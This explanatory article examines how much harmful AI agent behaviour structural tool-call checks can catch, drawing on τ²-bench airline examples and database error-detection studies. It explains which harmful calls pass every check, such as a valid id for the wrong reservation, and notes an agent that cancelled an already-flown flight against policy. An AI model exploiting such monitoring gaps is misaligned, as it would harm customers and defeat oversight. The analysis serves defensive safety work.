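# How Much Harmful AI Agent Behavior Structural Checks Can Catch

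## Agents, tool calls and integrity constraints

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step by calling tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that looks up a booking, sends an email or deletes a file. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool with given arguments. Companies now use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*.

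An agent with such tools can cancel the wrong ticket, refund money that nobody is owed, or pass one customer's data to another. One defence is a structural check, a fixed program that allows or refuses a tool call based on recorded facts, such as the fields of the call or the contents of a database, without interpreting natural language. Structural checks take little compute and return the same result for the same facts, but they miss some harmful calls because the recorded facts don't distinguish them from good ones.

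Database researchers have long worked on a similar problem. They write rules that valid data must satisfy, use software to search for violations, and measure how many of the real errors it finds. Much of the vocabulary for judging checks on agents comes from that work.

### How an agent calls a tool

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives it a prompt with instructions and a description of each tool. The model then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which consists of a function name and arguments in JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. This repeats until the task ends. The full record of messages, calls and results is called the trajectory.

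Once the harness has read a call, another program can inspect it and block it before the function runs. If the program blocks the call, the model receives an error message instead of a result and can try something else.

The simplest program of this kind is a schema validator. A schema is a formal description of which fields a record or tool call must have, and of their types and allowed values. A schema for a function that cancels an airline reservation could look like this:

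```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$" }
  },
  "required": ["reservation_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A call with the reservation id "JK9O19" passes. A call with no id fails, and so does one with the id "my last booking", because the pattern requires six capital letters or digits. The id "ZZZZZZ" passes even if no such reservation exists. The current draft standard, *JSON Schema* by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), requires a validator to accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself, so separate code has to check the database.

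Programmers can put that code inside the tool. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, prints the source of a tool for exchanging delivered items. The tool's schema requires an order number, the items to give back, the new items and a payment method. Its code refuses the exchange unless the order's status is "delivered", the old items belong to the order, the new ones are available and of the same product type, and any gift card used to pay has enough money on it.

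The description of this tool, which the model reads, also includes plain-English instructions to make only one exchange per order and to get an explicit yes from the customer first. The code enforces the first instruction, because a successful exchange changes the order's status to "exchange requested" and a second attempt then fails. Nothing enforces the second, so an exchange can succeed even if the agent never asks the customer.

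### The airline agent of τ²-bench

A convenient running example is that test's successor, *τ²-Bench*, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The airline part has 50 tasks, in which the agent talks to a customer played by a second language model and works on a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

The agent has 14 tools, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the list. Six only read data. They fetch a user, a reservation or a flight's status, list airports, and search for direct or one-stop flights. Another six write to the database or issue something of value: `book_reservation`, `cancel_reservation`, `send_certificate` (which issues a travel voucher), and one tool each for updating a reservation's flights, passengers and bags. Of the last two, one does arithmetic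 and the other hands the conversation to a human.

The prompt also contains a policy, the written rules the agent is told to follow. It sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. A reservation can have at most five passengers, and every payment method must already be in the customer's profile. Each passenger gets zero to four free checked bags, depending on membership level and cabin. Other rules depend on the conversation. For instance, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

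The cancellation rules matter most here. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot cancel and must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the booking is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason, which means health or weather.

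A warning to the agent appears directly below these conditions: "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". (An API is the interface through which the agent uses its tools.) So `cancel_reservation` will cancel a reservation that fails all four. Code does enforce some other rules. Yao and colleagues explain that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, whereas the agent has to work out the number of paid bags itself. Hong and colleagues observed that an agent cancelled a flight that had already flown, because the rule against it was only in the prompt.

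The benchmark grades the airline tasks mainly by checking whether the final database matches the expected one. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass this test without asking the customer for confirmation, so a successful run may still violate policy. GPT-4o solved 35% of the original airline tasks in 2024, and Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass 80% in this domain. The two figures are not strictly comparable. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known faults in grading or wording, and Sierra has since made corrections, most recently in *τ³-Bench* (2026).

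### Integrity constraints

An integrity constraint is a rule that every valid state of a database must satisfy. *Data Cleaning* (Chu, Ilyas and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers use such rules to find errors by treating any part of the data that breaks a rule as an error. The rules differ in how much data a program must read to check them.

A not-null rule requires a single cell to have a value. An allowed-values rule also applies to a single cell, whose content must be in a given list or range. A uniqueness rule applies to a whole column, which may not contain repeats. A foreign key requires a value in one table to also occur in another. A functional dependency requires rows that agree in one column to agree in a second. The usual example is that a zip code determines a state. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, within one row or across several.

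| Constraint | Rule | First row | Second row | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-null | Every passenger has a date of birth | Mia Li, 1990-04-05 | Kevin Smith, (empty) | The second row |
| Allowed values | Salary is above 45,000 | Anne, 99,000 | John, 9,100 | The second row |
| Uniqueness | No two employees share an id | e14, Mary | e14, Mike | The pair |
| Foreign key | A reservation's user id exists in the user table | User table: mia_li_2017 | Reservation table: JK9O19, mia_li_2071 | The second row, which has no matching user |
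| Functional dependency | Zip code determines state | 10083, NY | 10083, CA | The pair |
| Denial constraint | At equal level, nobody in New York City earns less than someone elsewhere | Level 3, New York City, 90,000 | Level 3, Denver, 95,000 | The pair |

The repeated id e14 comes from a sample table that Ilyas printed in *Effective Data Cleaning with Continuous Evaluation* (2016), and the pay rule is an example from Chu and colleagues. Written out for any two rows *t* and *u*, the pay rule is:

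$$\neg\,(t.\text{level}=u.\text{level} \,\wedge\, t.\text{city}=\text{NYC} \,\wedge\, u.\text{city}\neq\text{NYC} \,\wedge\, t.\text{pay}<u.\text{pay})$$

The zip code rule can be written in the same form, as a ban on two rows with the same zip code and different states. Functional dependencies are therefore a special case of denial constraints.

When a pair of rows breaks a rule, the program can detect that the pair contains an error but not which cell is wrong. If zip code 10083 is recorded once under New York and once under California, the error could be in either state or either zip code. Writing the rules also takes knowledge of the field and a good deal of time. Ilyas adds that raw company data often comes with too few declared constraints to reveal its errors. Analysts notice them much later, for example when a report shows managers earning less than their staff.

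### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a set of rules finds errors. Recall is the share of all real errors that the rules flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors.

Suppose a table has 1,000 records, of which 50 are wrong. The rules flag 40 records, and 30 of those are wrong. Precision is 30/40, or 75%, and recall is 30/50, or 60%. The rules miss 20 wrong records and flag 10 correct ones. Neither percentage means much alone, since a rule that flagged all 1,000 records would have 100% recall but only 5% precision.

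The same arithmetic works for agents if tool calls replace records. In an example with 1,000 calls, 50 are harmful, and the checks refuse 40 calls, 30 of them harmful. The other ten refusals are false blocks, meaning legitimate actions that a check refuses, such as a cancellation the customer was entitled to.

Calculating either number requires ground truth about which items are wrong, as Ilyas notes for data. Getting it for a table may mean phoning people to confirm their addresses. For an agent, someone has to decide whether each action did harm, and the answer can depend on what the customer wanted.

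### Consistency and truth

Recall stays below 100% even when the rules are good, for a reason long known in database theory. In *Database Design and Relational Theory*, C. J. Date defines a consistent database as one that conforms to all stated constraints. A program can test for consistency, but a database that passes the test may still contain false information.

Date gives an example in *The Question of Meaning* (2001). A table of suppliers has three constraints: a supplier's status is a number from 0 to 100, a supplier in London has status 20, and no two suppliers share a supplier number. A user enters supplier S6, named Smith, with status 50, in Rome. The entry satisfies all three constraints, so the system accepts it and treats it as fact, even if there is no supplier named Smith in Rome. If the user had entered London instead, the system would have rejected the row, because a London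 supplier must have status 20. For Date, the constraints together are the table's formal meaning, which only approximates what the table means to its users.

The logician Raymond Reiter went further and argued that constraints are not about the world in the first place. Take the rule that every employee has a social security number, and a database whose only entry is that Mary is an employee. As a statement about the world, the rule is perfectly compatible with this database, since Mary may well have a number that nobody has typed in. Yet any database designer would want the rule to count as broken. Reiter concluded that its real content is different: for everyone whom the database lists as an employee, the database must also list a number. With K for "it follows from the database that", he wrote it as

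$$\forall x\,\big(K\,\text{emp}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\, K\,\text{ss}(x,y)\big)$$

Every term in this formula that concerns Mary stands behind a K. A made-up number would satisfy it as well as the real one.

If a constraint correctly describes the world, a violation proves that something in the database is false or missing. Any particular row may still be false even if the database violates no constraints.

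### A permitted call that is still wrong

A structural check on a tool call is in the same position as Date's database. Yao and colleagues illustrate their airline test with a customer, Mia Li, who holds basic economy reservation JK9O19. She booked it at 6 p.m. on 14 May, 21 hours before the current time given in the policy. When she asks to cancel, the agent calls `cancel_reservation` with that reservation's ID. The call is correct because the booking is less than 24 hours old.

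Suppose that Li had booked two trips that evening, JK9O19 to Los Angeles and another to Denver, and wants to cancel Denver. The agent describes the Denver trip and she answers yes, but the agent sends JK9O19 in the cancellation call. The id has the right format, and the log contains her yes. The reservation exists and belongs to her, she has not flown any part of it, and it is still within the 24 hours. The call therefore goes through, and she loses the trip she wanted to keep. This is a semantic failure, meaning a harmful action that satisfies every structural check and is wrong only in its meaning or context.

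The Denver case is invented, but similar mistakes occur in real test runs. In the shop version of the test, GPT-4o made on average 0.46 calls per task with an id that did not exist, and a simple lookup stops all of those. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp from the inventory, and the simulated customer agreed without checking. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 failed runs by hand and attributed about 55% of them to wrong arguments or wrong information. These results are for a 2024 model, and current models fail less often, but a lookup still cannot detect a wrong lamp with a valid id.

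The agent that cancelled an already-flown flight made a different sort of mistake. The date of the flight was in the database, and a few lines of code could have compared it with the clock. Both cancellations harm someone, and only one of them breaks a rule that a program can test. What matters for safety is how harmful actions divide between the two:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful actions that break at least one checkable rule}}{\text{all harmful actions}}$$

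Recall, the share of harmful actions that the rules would refuse, has to be reported with the number of legitimate actions that the same rules would refuse. Both figures depend on which rules are counted. The tools in τ²-bench enforce few of the cancellation rules in its policy, so recall would be far lower if measured with the existing code than with every rule a programmer could have written.

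## Which data errors rules detect

Researchers have counted how many real database errors a set of rules catches. *Detecting Data Errors* (Abedjan, Chu and colleagues, 2016) ran eight data-cleaning tools on five data sets and compared the cells each tool flagged with corrected versions of the same data. Earlier studies had mostly tested such tools on errors the researchers had planted themselves, so it was unclear how well the tools worked on ordinary dirty data.

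They define an error as a cell whose value differs from its ground truth. This includes a false entry that satisfies every constraint, like Date's nonexistent supplier in Rome, and a street written "Str" where the owner's standard calls for "ST". Every wrong cell counts equally, so the recall figures below measure the share of wrong cells detected, regardless of how much damage each one does.

Abedjan and colleagues sort errors into four types. An outlier lies far from the other values in its column, such as Chu and colleagues' example of a salary three standard deviations from the mean. Duplicates are separate records of the same person or thing, and if two of them disagree, at least one contains an error. A rule violation breaks an integrity constraint. A pattern violation has the wrong format, spelling or kind of content, such as a city in a column of countries. The types overlap. For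 example, a misspelt state can be a pattern violation and also break the rule that zip code determines state.

### Five data sets and 55 rules

Four of the data sets contain errors that arose in normal use. The fifth, BlackOak, has synthetic errors, and Abedjan and colleagues included it for comparison.

| Data set | Contents | Wrong cells | Where the correct values came from | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
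| MIT | Suppliers of the university | 6.7% | Finance staff went through 13,603 records | 8 |
| Merck | IT services and software at a drug company | 19.7% | The company's own cleaning script | 14 |
| Animal | Captures of small wild animals, 1993 to 2012 | 0.1% | The field scientists corrected their records | 4 |
| Rayyan | References for literature reviews | 35% | The researchers checked 1,000 references | 24 |
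| BlackOak | Names and addresses | 34% | The clean original, to which a company had added errors | 5 |

DC-Clean, the tool that matters most here, searches for violations of denial constraints. Four other tools check formats. A user of OpenRefine or Trifacta looks through the distinct values in a column and writes patterns that good values match, while Pentaho and Knime run similar checks as steps in a data pipeline. Katara compares values with a reference list, such as a list of animal species. dBoost looks for outliers with three statistical methods, and Tamr looks for duplicates.

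The rule sets were short, totaling 55 rules. In the MIT data, the zip code determines the state, a tax number determines the company name, and a supplier with a tax number must have a phone number. In the animal data, a tag number determines the species, and if two captures have the same tag, the later one must be marked as a recapture. Rayyan's rules mostly require fields such as author and journal title to be filled in.

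The figures are for a short, well-tuned set of rules. The set-up favoured the tools because the researchers compared the flags from a first run with the ground truth, then adjusted the rules and settings to do better. For Merck, they also inferred the rules from the same cleaning script that produced the correct values. But they held the tools back by not writing custom programs for any data set, and a determined programmer could have added rules.

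### What the constraint tool found

| Data set | Errors in the checked data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 39,158 | 25% | 14% |
| Merck | 27,208 | 99% | 78% |
| Animal | 1,394 | 12% | 53% |
| Rayyan | 3,853 | 74% | 55% |
| BlackOak (synthetic) | 383,003 | 46% | 43% |

Mean recall on the four data sets without synthetic errors is 50%. Abedjan and colleagues don't give this average; it is calculated from their figures. Pooling all the errors, which gives MIT and Merck the most weight, lowers recall to about 41%. Leaving out Merck, where the rules came from the answer key, also gives 41%.

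The variation in detection rates between datasets matters more than the average. Most of MIT's errors were in addresses and company names, such as missing street numbers, wrong capitals and values in the wrong column. These errors don't violate a rule about zip codes and states, so the eight rules found one error in seven. Merck's errors were mostly inconsistent formats and codes, and 14 single-column rules covered most of them.

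### Why formatting tools succeed at MIT and fail on Animal

The format checkers' results follow a different pattern. The next table gives recall for each kind of tool. For outlier detection, it uses the best of dBoost's three methods.

| Data set | Constraints (DC-Clean) | Formats (OpenRefine) | Formats (Trifacta) | Reference list (Katara) | Outliers (dBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 14% | 86% | 86% | 1% | 29% |
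| Merck | 78% | 78% | 78% | not run | 32% |
| Animal | 53% | 0.1% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Rayyan | 55% | 60% | 59% | 39% | 39% |
| BlackOak (synthetic) | 43% | 95% | 93% | 6% | 73% |

In the MIT data set, OpenRefine and Trifacta found six times as many errors as the constraint tool. In the Animal data set, they found almost none, while the constraint tool found half. The results differ because the data sets contain different kinds of errors. Most of the MIT errors are formatting mistakes, such as "Street" in place of "ST", which a program can detect from that cell alone. The field scientists who collected the Animal data wrote each capture on paper and typed it into a spreadsheet later, so the errors are mostly plausible but false values. If someone types 52 grams for an animal that weighed 25, the entry is still a number in the normal range.

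The constraint tool could find some of these errors because the scientists caught many animals more than once. If tag 311 belongs to a mouse in one record and a vole in another, at least one record is wrong, even though each looks fine alone. The rules for Animal all compare captures with the same tag. They detect a false value only if another record contradicts it, and an animal caught once has no second record to compare.

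A malformed reservation id in a tool call is like the errors in the MIT data, while a valid id for the wrong reservation is like those in Animal. A program can catch the wrong reservation only if other recorded information conflicts with it.

A tool can work well and still have low recall. Tamr found every duplicate in the MIT data, but its recall there was 2% because few of the errors involved duplicates. The outlier methods did poorly because they look for rare values. When many people make the same mistake, the wrong value is common and these methods miss it.

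### Why rules flag correct cells

A violated rule doesn't show which cell is wrong, so Abedjan and colleagues count every cell in a violation as flagged, which helps recall but lowers precision. The tool flags four cells for the two rows that put zip code 10083 in different states. If only "California" is wrong, precision is 25%.

Precision is even lower in larger groups. Suppose nine rows pair the code with New York and one pairs it with California. The California row conflicts with each of the other nine, so all 20 cells are flagged although only one is wrong, and precision falls to 5%. On Animal, the constraint tool had 53% recall and 12% precision, which means it flagged about 6,000 cells to find about 740 errors.

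A program can flag fewer cells by predicting which ones are wrong. *HoloDetect* (2019), a paper on a machine-learning detector, tested plain constraint checking as a baseline, along with a version that flagged only the cells a repair program would change. On hospital data with planted typos, the second version raised precision from 3% to 95%, while recall fell only from 37% to 35%. On census data with planted errors, precision rose from 50% to 89%, but recall fell from nearly 100% to 39% because the repair program often changed the wrong cell or none.

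Some rules also don't hold in the real world. One of the rules for BlackOak is that zip code determines city. Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* that this rule would fail in Austria, where postal code 4232 covers nine municipalities and Vienna alone has 23 codes. A program that enforced the rule there would flag correct addresses as errors.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a rule catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct cells. At Rayyan's error rate of 35%, 96% of its flags would be real errors. At Animal's 0.1%, only 5% would be. Ordinary tables seem closer to Animal than to Rayyan. *Auto-Test* (2025) reports that human labellers found errors in 47 of 1,200 spreadsheet columns sampled from the web, or 3.9%. Likewise, if an agent rarely does harm, checks that wrongly refuse even a small share of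 its harmless calls can block more harmless calls than harmful ones.

A check on a tool call avoids one part of the problem because it only has to accept or refuse a single request, not find the wrong cell among twenty. But if the record it compares the call with is false, it will refuse a legitimate action.

### Running several tools together

Individual tools averaged 47% precision and 36% recall, so Abedjan and colleagues tried combining them. The simplest combination is the union, which flags a cell if any tool flags it.

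| Data set | Precision of the union | Recall of the union |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 24% | 93% |
| Merck | 33% | 85% |
| Animal | 13% | 58% |
| Rayyan | 47% | 85% |
| BlackOak (synthetic) | 39% | 99% |

Recall is high on every dataset except Animal, but gaining the last few points means checking many more cells. On the MIT data, OpenRefine alone reached 86% recall with 95% precision. The union of the tools raises recall to 93%, which catches about 2,700 more errors but adds more than 110,000 flags, so a person would have to check roughly 40 extra cells for each extra error. Better rules could have caught some of the errors the union missed, but no tool in the study could have caught the rest.

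One remedy is to flag a cell only if at least two tools agree, but this discards real errors that only one tool can detect. It works well on BlackOak, where the errors overlap heavily. A quarter of the errors found there belong to all four types and under 2% to a single type, so recall stays above 90% even if four tools must agree. On Animal, 701 of the 802 errors that the tools collectively found were only constraint violations, and another 59 were only pattern violations. Requiring two tools to agree there cuts recall from 58% to 3%.

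Abedjan and colleagues therefore prefer to decide tool by tool, with a rule about cost. Let *C* be the cost of having a person check one flag and *V* the value of finding one real error. If a tool produces *P* correct flags and *N* false ones, it pays for itself when

$$P\,V > (P+N)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{P}{P+N} > \frac{C}{V}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the tool's precision. So a tool is worth running only if its precision exceeds *C*/*V*.

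If checking a flag costs $2 and finding an error saves $10, checking saves money only when more than 20% of flags are real errors. On the MIT data, 100 flags from the constraint tool cost $200 to check and contain 25 real errors worth $250, a gain of $50. On Animal, 100 flags contain only 12 real errors worth $120, a loss of $80. If finding an error in the animal records saved $20 instead, checking those flags would gain $40.

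Precision is easy to estimate on new data, because someone can check a sample of the flags, whereas recall requires knowing all the errors. The researchers therefore checked 5% of each tool's flags and picked the tool with the highest estimated precision. After checking the rest of its flags, they removed those cells from the other tools' lists and estimated again. They stopped once no remaining tool's estimated precision beat a set threshold. With a threshold of 10%, they checked 35% of the union's flags on Merck and still found 92% of its errors.

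On Animal, the procedure fails at a precision threshold of 20% because it drops the constraint tool, the only one that could detect plausible false values. The remaining tools can find at most 101 of the 1,394 errors, or 7%. For a check that blocks an agent's actions, *C* would include the legitimate work it holds up and *V* the harm it prevents. A check with 12% precision would be worthwhile if preventing one harm outweighed about eight refusals.

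### Synthetic errors flatter the tools

The MIT and BlackOak datasets both contain addresses, but nearly every tool did better on BlackOak, whose errors are synthetic. The constraint tool's recall was 43% on BlackOak and 14% on MIT. Recall was 73% and 7% for dBoost's simplest outlier method, and 63% and 2% for duplicate detection. Abedjan and colleagues concluded that future work in the area should stop using synthetic errors. Their comparison is loose because BlackOak also has five times the error rate and many more duplicates, but later results point the same way.

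*HoloDetect* has the starkest contrast between planted and real errors. Its constraint-checking baseline had a recall of 37%, 85% and nearly 100% on three data sets with planted errors, but zero on two with real errors, Animal and a set of Chicago food inspections.

Those zeros may reflect the choice of rules as much as the errors themselves, because recall depends on both the rule set and the labelled errors. Abedjan and colleagues measured 53% recall on Animal, but the two papers use different ground truth for that dataset. *HoloDetect* lists 8,077 errors, and the earlier study lists 1,394. The errors in the food data include conflicting zip codes for the same restaurant, which a functional dependency can detect.

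The way researchers plant errors explains much of the gap. BART, a widely used program, takes clean data and a list of constraints and changes values to break the constraints. Two of the three datasets with planted errors in *HoloDetect* came from BART. A detector with similar constraints will find such errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, add that the results rarely look real. BART may change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" or a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". Real flight data contains errors that BART doesn't produce, such as "Not available" entered as an arrival time.

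Liu and colleagues trained a language model on real errors to generate better imitations, then tested existing detectors on both the real and the generated errors. Even these imitations are an unreliable test of how well rules detect real errors. Horizon, a constraint-based detector, found 83% of the generated errors in a set of company data but only 36% of the real ones. On flight data, it found 54% of the generated errors and 80% of the real ones.

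Researchers still inject errors into test data because real data with known errors are scarce. The benchmark *REIN* (2023) needed data sets with realistic errors, a clean version and a prediction task. It found two and injected errors into the others, partly with BART. Anyone who tests structural checks on agents is tempted to do the same, because writing a harmful call that breaks a known rule is much easier than collecting harmful calls that agents really made.

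### Later measurements on real errors

Studies since 2016 support the main finding that recall varies widely between data sets. *ZeroED* (2025), a paper on error detection with language models, ran the rule-based tool NADEEF with constraints and patterns from earlier public code. It also gives the rate of each error type, which lets readers calculate the share of errors that break a rule. The table covers the four *ZeroED* data sets with real errors. It omits the hospital data, which *ZeroED* lists as real but *HoloDetect* describes as containing injected typos.

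| Data set | Share of errors that violate a rule | Precision of NADEEF | Recall of NADEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100% | 42% | 93% |
| Rayyan | 39% | 74% | 56% |
| Beers | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Movies | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Recall depends on the share of errors that violate a rule. The Flights dataset lists times for the same flights from many websites, so a wrong time usually conflicts with another entry. In the beer data, few errors conflict with anything. The 10% recall on Movies comes from format patterns, which NADEEF also ran. The Rayyan figures nearly match those from 2016, but because the rules were inherited, this is more a repeat of the old measurement than a new one.

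Liu and colleagues found similar variation. On real errors, Horizon's recall was 80% for flights, 36% for companies, 14% for marketing data and 3% for movies. Holistic, another constraint-based detector, had a recall of 83% for flights, 1% for companies and 11% for movies, and had not finished the marketing data after a day. Neither detector's precision exceeded 46% on any of these data sets. Mean recall over the four data sets is 42% for NADEEF and 33% for Horizon, somewhat below the 2016 figure of one half.

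All these rule sets were limited to what people had written down. Glock and colleagues had language models write the rules instead. Their program gives a model a short description of the data and a row that contains an error, and the model proposes rules that would have caught the error. The program then discards rules that don't run, miss the original error, or duplicate other rules. The final sets had between 2 and 136 rules. On four of five data sets, they flagged at least half of the faulty rows with no false flags. On the fifth, which contains tax records, accepting six false flags raised the share of faulty rows flagged by about 70 percentage points, to over 99%.

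These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Glock and colleagues count rows, so a row with three errors counts as found if a rule flags one of them. Several of their data sets also have synthetic errors. Their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for each error type are more informative. Rules against extra text inside a field, such as a district name after a postal code, scored 0.87. Rules against contradictions between fields scored 0.40, the lowest of the nine types. These rules have so far helped most with errors visible in a single cell.

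The study closest to the case of agents examines a language model's own mistakes. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to collect measurements of crystals from scientific papers. The measurements included how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. A first set of checks stopped 402 of 816 values. Of 112 accepted values compared with hand-curated figures from the same three papers, 30 were defective.

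The next checks were rules that need no knowledge of the right answer. The symmetry of a crystal forces some of its coefficients to be zero, so a nonzero value for one of those coefficients must be wrong. Two records with identical conditions must agree. One equation ties three coefficients together, and for one crystal it implied a value of 103 where the database had 10.73, which exposed a misplaced decimal point. The rules raised 29 flags and caught 21 of the 30 defective values, a recall of 70% and a precision of 72%. Five flags fell on correct values, four of them because a correct record conflicted with a wrong one.

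The 70% is a rough figure because it comes from a small stress test on three dense older papers. The test does show that detection depends heavily on writing the rules out in full. The first set of checks applied a symmetry rule to only one class of crystal, and extending it to every class was the improvement that took the least effort in the study. Nine defective values still got through. Two were unit errors that the equation could not test because other values were missing or mislabelled. The other seven were correct numbers that the model had stored under the wrong label, in places where the crystal's symmetry allows a value.

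## Data errors that satisfy every rule

Software misses some errors because nobody wrote a rule that would catch them, and others because no rule could tell them apart from correct values. Writing more rules helps only with the first kind. Abedjan and colleagues estimated how many errors were of each kind by examining those that all their tools had missed.

### Upper-bound recall

They asked what recall the tools would reach if an oracle had configured them, meaning someone who already knew every useful rule, pattern and setting. Having no oracle, they used the ground truth. For each missed error, they checked whether it belonged to a type that one of the tools can detect. If a new functional dependency would have exposed the error, for instance, they counted it as a success for the constraint tool. They call the result the upper-bound recall:

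$$\text{upper-bound recall} = \frac{\text{errors found} + \text{missed errors that a better configuration would find}}{\text{all errors}}$$

For Rayyan, this gives (3,275 + 231)/3,853, or 91%.

| Data set | Errors found | Missed for lack of a rule | Out of reach | Recall | Upper-bound recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 36,410 | 1,950 | 798 | 93% | 98% |
| Merck | 23,049 | 4,101 | 58 | 85% | over 99% |
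| Animal | 802 | 0 | 592 | 58% | 58% |
| Rayyan | 3,275 | 231 | 347 | 85% | 91% |
| BlackOak (synthetic) | 382,928 | 0 | 75 | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures cover all the tools together. Abedjan and colleagues give no upper bound for the constraint tool alone, which could not be higher.

On Merck, one more formatting rule would have caught 98% of the errors the tools missed. Some of Rayyan's missed errors are page ranges such as 122-6, which should read 122-126, and a simple text pattern can find those. On Animal, the researchers could not name a rule that would catch any of the 592 missed errors, 42% of the total.

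Missing rules explain 78% of the missed errors on the four data sets without synthetic errors, or 56% excluding Merck. Writing those rules would therefore catch many of the missed errors. But better rules would not catch any more errors on Animal, the data set where most errors are plausible false values.

The upper bound is generous because Abedjan and colleagues had seen each error before they decided whether a rule could catch it, which makes a rule easier to think of. They also ignored precision, so a rule counts even if it would flag thousands of correct cells. On the other hand, the bound holds only for the columns they had. For example, a rule can catch a wrong city only if the table also has a zip code.

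### The errors out of reach

| Remaining error | Why it passes | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal: a plausible false value, such as the wrong species | The species exists, and no other record contradicts it | A second capture, or the paper form from the field |
| One city in place of another | The city exists, and the record has no zip code | A zip code |
| MIT: a wrong address or an incomplete company name | The format is normal | A company register, or a call to the supplier |
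| BlackOak: a wrong or misspelt surname | Surnames follow no fixed pattern | A list of surnames, or an identity document |
| Merck: an arbitrary value in the status column | The values don't repeat, so they form no pattern | Someone who works with the system |

Abedjan and colleagues suggest specialised dictionaries for the surnames and the animals. A dictionary would catch "Smiht", but not a real surname that belongs to someone else. For the animals, Katara already had the scientists' own list of species and still found only 4% of the errors.

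### An address service and extra tables

The researchers then tried two ways of bringing in outside data. The first was an online service that matches an address to the closest one in its database and returns it in a standard format. Free access was limited, so they ran it on 1,000 rows each from MIT and BlackOak.

The service alone found about two-thirds of the errors in the MIT sample and 61% of those in BlackOak, with precision of 71% and 72% respectively. It checks only address fields, where its recall was above 97%. Yet it found just 2 errors on MIT and 13 on BlackOak that the other tools had missed, because nearly all the address errors were formatting mistakes that the format checkers also flag. The service also can't tell when a real address is listed for the wrong supplier, because its database records which addresses exist but not which supplier occupies each one.

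Some of its false flags came from ambiguous addresses. "Jamaica Plain" and "Boston" can both be correct for the same house.

The second remedy was to join extra tables from the data owners so that new rules could compare old and new columns. MIT supplied a table of payment addresses, which added seven columns and allowed seven new denial constraints. The constraint tool's recall rose from 14% to 20% and its precision from 25% to 31%. The paper reports that the new rules exposed 32 more errors, but this count and the recall figures must have different bases, because six points of recall on the full MIT data would be over 2,000 errors. On BlackOak, three new columns and four new rules found no errors that the old rules had missed, although the duplicate detector's recall rose from 63% to 68%.

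The researchers call this a best case because they used only columns that joined cleanly. They tried neither remedy on Animal, where the largest share of errors could not be caught.

### Constraints learned from other tables

Later researchers have tried to supply the missing rules automatically. HoloClean (2017) combined constraints, reference data and statistics in one probabilistic model, and Raha (2019) learned to detect errors from a few rows that a person had labelled. *Auto-Test* learns constraints from about 250,000 columns of other people's tables and applies them to new tables, so it requires neither labels nor hand-written rules.

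Each learned constraint has a condition and a test. For example, one constraint applies to columns in which at least 85% of the values score above 0.75 on a program that recognises country names, and it flags any value in them that scores below 0.01, such as the misspelling "Liechstein". The system generates 26,673 candidate constraints, uses the training tables to estimate how often each would raise a false alarm, and keeps the best 500.

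The researchers tested it on 2,400 real columns in which people had marked the errors. At 80% precision, it found about 22% of the errors in spreadsheets and 12% in relational tables (recall calculated from the published F1 scores). GPT-4 found around 80% of the errors but never reached 80% precision because it raised too many false alarms, often on correct code names, abbreviations and company jargon.

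Planted errors were again easier to find. When the researchers added values from unrelated columns to the spreadsheets at a rate of 20%, recall at the same precision rose to about 40%.

On nine older benchmark data sets, the learned constraints flagged 183 cells, of which 174 were errors according to the ground truth. Five of the other nine were also real errors, but were not marked in the benchmarks. Most of the errors found were in the Movies data set, in columns that no published rule covered.

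So learned constraints can catch some of the errors that break unwritten rules, with few false alarms. They catch few of the errors that break no rule at all, because each constraint checks a single column for values that don't belong there. It can flag "Germany" in a column of US states, but it would miss a real state that is wrong for that row. Misspelt surnames are also hard to catch, because simple column classifiers give low scores to rare but correct names such as "Omayra", and a detector strict enough to catch every misspelling would flag those too.

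### Language models as error detectors

A language model's general knowledge should help detect values in a table that look normal but are false. *ZeroED* groups similar values and has a language model label a representative 5% of the data as right or wrong. The model also writes small checking programs, whose results become inputs for a classifier. *ZeroED* then extends the labels to similar values, adds artificial errors, and trains the classifier to judge every cell.

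| Data set | Errors | *ZeroED*: precision | *ZeroED*: recall | Raha: precision | Raha: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Real | 94% | 59% | 72% | 61% |
| Beers | Real | 89% | 69% | 74% | 64% |
| Rayyan | Real | 78% | 69% | 53% | 35% |
| Movies | Real | 72% | 81% | 38% | 37% |
| Hospital | Planted typos | 94% | 72% | 73% | 7% |
| Billionaire | Planted | 77% | 77% | 28% | 13% |

Raha had only two labelled rows per data set here. On most of the data sets, it needed more than 20 to match *ZeroED*.

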